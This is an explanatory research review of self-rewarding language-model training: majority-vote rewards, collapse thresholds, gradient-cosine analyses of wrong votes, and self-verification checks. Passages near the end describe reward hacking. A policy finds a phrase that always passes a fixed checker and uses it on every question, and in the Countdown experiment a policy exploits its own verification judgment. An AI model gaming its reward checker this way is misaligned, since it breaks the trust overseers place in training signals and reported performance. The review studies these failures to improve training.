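For an initial logit of 0.5 and noise of 0.01, the critical number is about 900 questions when the coupling is 0.1. Doubling the coupling to 0.2 reduces it to about 225. These figures are rough. Solving the equations numerically with the same noise gives about 700 for the weaker coupling, and simulations with sampling noise gave 536.

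At the start of the simulations, the leading answer was right on 80% of questions. Above the threshold, accuracy fell to 50% while the vote reward approached 1, because every question ended up with the same answer. When all the questions started with logits above 1.32, none of the answers changed, even in training runs ten times as long. Batch size had little effect on the threshold.

Ding then tested the idea on small Transformers, the type of network used in language models. The task was to determine whether the first three of six digits have a larger sum than the last three. Each network trained briefly on correct answers and then on its own votes. In one ordinary network, none of the six runs collapsed with 16 training questions, and all six did with 512 or more.

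A second design ran the network on the original digits and again with the two halves swapped, then subtracted one output from the other. The subtraction cancels any bias that is the same for all inputs. None of the 168 runs with this design collapsed. When Ding added a strong shared bias, 335 of 336 runs collapsed. This is good evidence that a shared bias can cause the collapse, at least in small networks.

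Predicting collapse from measurements made before training was much harder. When a predicted probability above 50% is counted as a prediction of collapse, Ding's best predictor was right in 71% of cases, while always predicting collapse would have been right in 73%. It was better at ranking runs by risk, but it underestimated how often they would collapse. The theory predicted almost no growth in the shared bias for one network, yet that network collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. The underestimates occur partly because training changes how strongly questions affect one another, while the theory treats this as fixed, but that does not explain the result for this network.

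Ding tried to fix this by adding a bonus for keeping + and − equally common across each batch. With a large enough bonus, none of 24 runs ended with one answer to nearly every question, but accuracy still fell to about chance. The networks had adopted another rule that was unrelated to the task and gave each answer about half the time, so checking for repeated answers would not have revealed the failure.

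Ding tested no pretrained language models. Nobody has measured the coupling in the model that He and colleagues used, so the formula cannot yet explain why its threshold fell between 128 and 512 questions. A fuller version of the theory adds a second kind of sharing, in which settling on the leading answer to one question helps the model settle on the leading answers to others. If this effect is strong enough, collapse does not occur, however many questions there are. But the effect strengthens the answers the model already prefers, so it cannot by itself turn a wrong answer into a right one.

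### How wrong votes can cancel

Zuo and colleagues found that a model trained on votes can become more accurate than the original model's vote. Sharpening alone cannot explain this, so something the model learns from other questions must change its answers.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* explains such gains by analysing the whole batch of questions behind an update. Each response has a gradient, the direction of change in the model's weights that would raise that response's probability fastest. An update adds up the gradients of all responses in the batch, weighted by their advantages. The paper scores the same responses once with votes and once with reference answers, then compares the two sums using cosine similarity. Questions where the vote was right contribute equally to both sums, so any difference comes from wrong votes.

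A cosine of 1 would be an unfair standard for a small batch, because even two updates based on reference answers differ if they come from different questions. The researchers therefore split the questions into two halves and calculated

c = X / √(Y × Z)

X is the cosine between the vote update on one half and the reference-answer update on the other. Y is the cosine between the two halves' reference-answer updates, and Z is the cosine between their vote updates. Dividing X by √(Y × Z) corrects for the noise from using a limited number of questions, so c estimates the cosine that a very large batch would give.

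| Model | Reference vs reference (Y) | Vote vs reference (X) | Corrected cosine (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 |

Sampling error can put an estimate slightly above 1, and none of the five estimates differs significantly from 1. Apart from noise, then, votes and reference answers pushed these models in the same direction at the start of training. This held even for Qwen3-4B-Base, where the vote was wrong on 76 of the 164 questions compared.

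The errors cancelled because they pointed in unrelated directions. Suppose each question contributes 0.2 in a direction that helps on all questions, and each wrong vote adds an error of size 1. With 100 questions and 36 wrong votes, the useful contributions add up to 20. The errors add up to about √36, or 6, if they are unrelated, and to 36 if they all point the same way. With 400 questions and 144 wrong votes, the useful contributions add up to 80, and the errors add up to about 12 if they are unrelated and 144 if they all point the same way. A larger batch therefore reduces the relative effect of unrelated errors but not of errors that point the same way.

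Measurements on Qwen3-4B-Base match the first case. The vote's errors on different questions were about as unrelated as the gradients from a purely random reward, while the gradients from reference answers had a clear common direction. A wrong vote also had little influence on its own question, because in batches of at least 64 questions, a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. The researchers estimated that the batch update would still increase the reward for right answers on 82% of the 76 questions with wrong votes.

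They tested the explanation by corrupting reference-answer rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base in two ways. One version flipped rewards at random. The other flipped about the same share by giving the longest correct responses a reward of 0 and the shortest incorrect ones a reward of 1.

| Share of rewards flipped | Corrected cosine, random flips | Corrected cosine, flips by rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
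| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Random flips made the update smaller without changing its average direction. But when the rule flipped 30% of the rewards, the update pointed slightly away from the one based on correct rewards.

Other rewards fell between these extremes. A learned reward model had a corrected cosine of 0.982, and self-certainty had 0.902, or 0.969 after adjustment for response length (only 0.76 to 0.79 on the two Llama models). Rewarding length alone gave −0.415, so encouraging longer responses was a mistake in this model. That fits the earlier result in which a plain length penalty did better than entropy rewards.

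The main comparison leaves out questions on which all 16 responses were right or all were wrong, because reference answers give no update there. Votes still do, as in the earlier example where two matching wrong answers received all the reinforcement. Including these questions for Qwen3-4B-Base gave a corrected cosine of 0.985, still not significantly below 1. But the part of the vote update that pointed away from the reference update grew from 43% to 75% of the reference update's size. On a very hard training set with few right answers, there would be much more error to cancel.

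Similar updates did not lead to equally good models. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the same questions in the same order, with rewards based on either votes or reference answers. After 20 steps, the accuracy of single responses on MATH-500 had risen by 23.7 points with vote rewards and 26.2 points with reference answers. The accuracy of the most common answer among 64 responses rose from 74.7% to 84.5% with reference answers, but only to 77.2% with vote rewards, about a quarter as large a gain.

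Doubling the batch to 512 questions did not close the gap, possibly because the errors at different steps were slightly related (average cosine 0.03) and so added up a little faster than unrelated errors would. The runs lasted only 26 steps on one model, and after ten steps the advantage of reference answers was still comparable to the variation between random seeds. The experiment explains early gains better than it explains collapse, which came much later in He and colleagues' longer runs.

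### Errors that many questions share

The theories describe different parts of the same process. Sharpening explains why training on the vote for a question rarely corrects the model's answer to it. The gradient analysis explains why the model can improve anyway, since the useful parts of many updates add up while scattered errors cancel. Ding's theory describes an error that does not cancel because it affects every question in the same way. For example, once a model starts ending its solutions to unrelated problems with "0", training on each vote makes it do so more often, and a larger batch does not cancel the error.

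Nobody has yet followed one language model from the early improvement through the later failure and measured whether its errors become shared. The combined explanation fits the experiments, but the link between the early and late stages is an inference.

How errors relate to one another seems to matter more than how many there are. Wang and colleagues prove an upper limit on the error of a model trained on votes. The limit includes the share of questions on which the answer the model gives most often is wrong, and neither more samples nor more training data reduces that share. But the limit covers the worst case, in which errors never cancel, so a model trained on votes that are wrong 40% of the time will not necessarily be wrong that often itself.

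The same reasoning applies to a consistency penalty. Suppose a checker marks each reasoning path as good or bad and is wrong 20% of the time. If its mistakes are random, the average update keeps its direction and shrinks by 40%, so training is slower but still useful. If the mistakes all favour a certain length, phrase or format, the same error rate can greatly change the update's direction. The scores described earlier have many errors of this second kind. Learned scorers overrate certain wording, a translator fails on certain kinds of sentence, and a score for straight paths penalises backtracking even when it is justified.

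Developers could check for this problem before a long training run. They would need trusted labels for a few hundred questions, with several responses to each. They could then calculate the training update from the penalty and the one from the labels, and compare their directions. This would reveal more than the checker's accuracy, which doesn't distinguish scattered errors from shared ones.

A good result at the start would not be enough, so the comparison would have to continue during training, with fresh labels for the policy's new responses. A fixed checker makes the same mistake whenever it sees the same text, so its errors seem random only until the policy finds what causes them. If the policy discovers a phrase that always passes, it can use that phrase on every question, and an error that once affected a few scattered answers can then affect all of them. Updating the checker along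 with the policy may not help. Yang and colleagues warn that the two can adapt to each other while performance on independent measures stagnates or falls.

### Safer uses and outside checks

Despite the risk of collapse, He and colleagues see a use for votes in training on a small set of test questions. When Qwen3-1.7B-Base was trained on the 40 questions of AMC 2023, its vote reward and accuracy both rose and then levelled off, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 also rose. Training was equally stable in the experiment with 32 badly labelled questions, but the model became certain of wrong answers to all of them.

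They also use collapse to test a starting model. The Model Collapse Step is the number of updates on majority-vote rewards before fewer than 1% of those rewards match the ones that reference answers would give. Models that took more updates to collapse tended to gain more from later training on reference answers. Across seven models from three families, this measure predicted the gains better than a common alternative, which compares how often a model succeeds in one attempt with how often it succeeds at least once in 256 attempts.

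The test uses fewer tokens than full training because developers can choose settings that make models collapse quickly. It took about 1.2 billion tokens for all seven models, compared with 6.7 billion for training each of them on reference answers. He et al. say the test needs no reference answers, but by their definition someone has to compare the vote rewards with correct ones. A small labelled sample might be enough for this. The seven models collapsed after either 14 to 22 updates or 112 to 195, so the test may be better at separating weak starting models from strong ones than at ranking similar models.

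The researchers recommend getting past the limits of votes and confidence by basing rewards on tasks where checking an answer is easier than finding it. They tested this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. The model wrote a solution, and its reward was its own judgment, given in response to a separate prompt, of whether the solution used the right numbers and reached the target.

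This self-verification led to higher accuracy than rewarding average log-probability, with both the 1.7-billion- and 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base models. Around update 200, the policy began to exploit its own judgment and the rewards became less accurate. Their accuracy then recovered, while the share of correct solutions kept rising. An instruction-tuned version of the smaller model improved from above 60% accuracy to above 80%. Self-verification worked with both checking prompts the researchers tried on that version, but with only one on the base model.

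He et al. class self-verification as an external reward, although the model being trained gives the verdict. Self-verification worked on the puzzle because checking a sum is much easier than finding one. Judging whether a long argument is valid may be nearly as hard as writing it, and a model that misunderstands a rule can make the same mistake when writing an argument and when judging it. The puzzle therefore provides little evidence about using a model to judge its own reasoning steps.

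Some checks are fully separate from the model. A program can compare a proposed integral with numerical values, run code against tests, or check a formal proof. Other methods reward a model for predicting what comes next in existing text. As He and colleagues point out, a proof checker does not become less strict when the model improves, although the formal statement still has to match the question.
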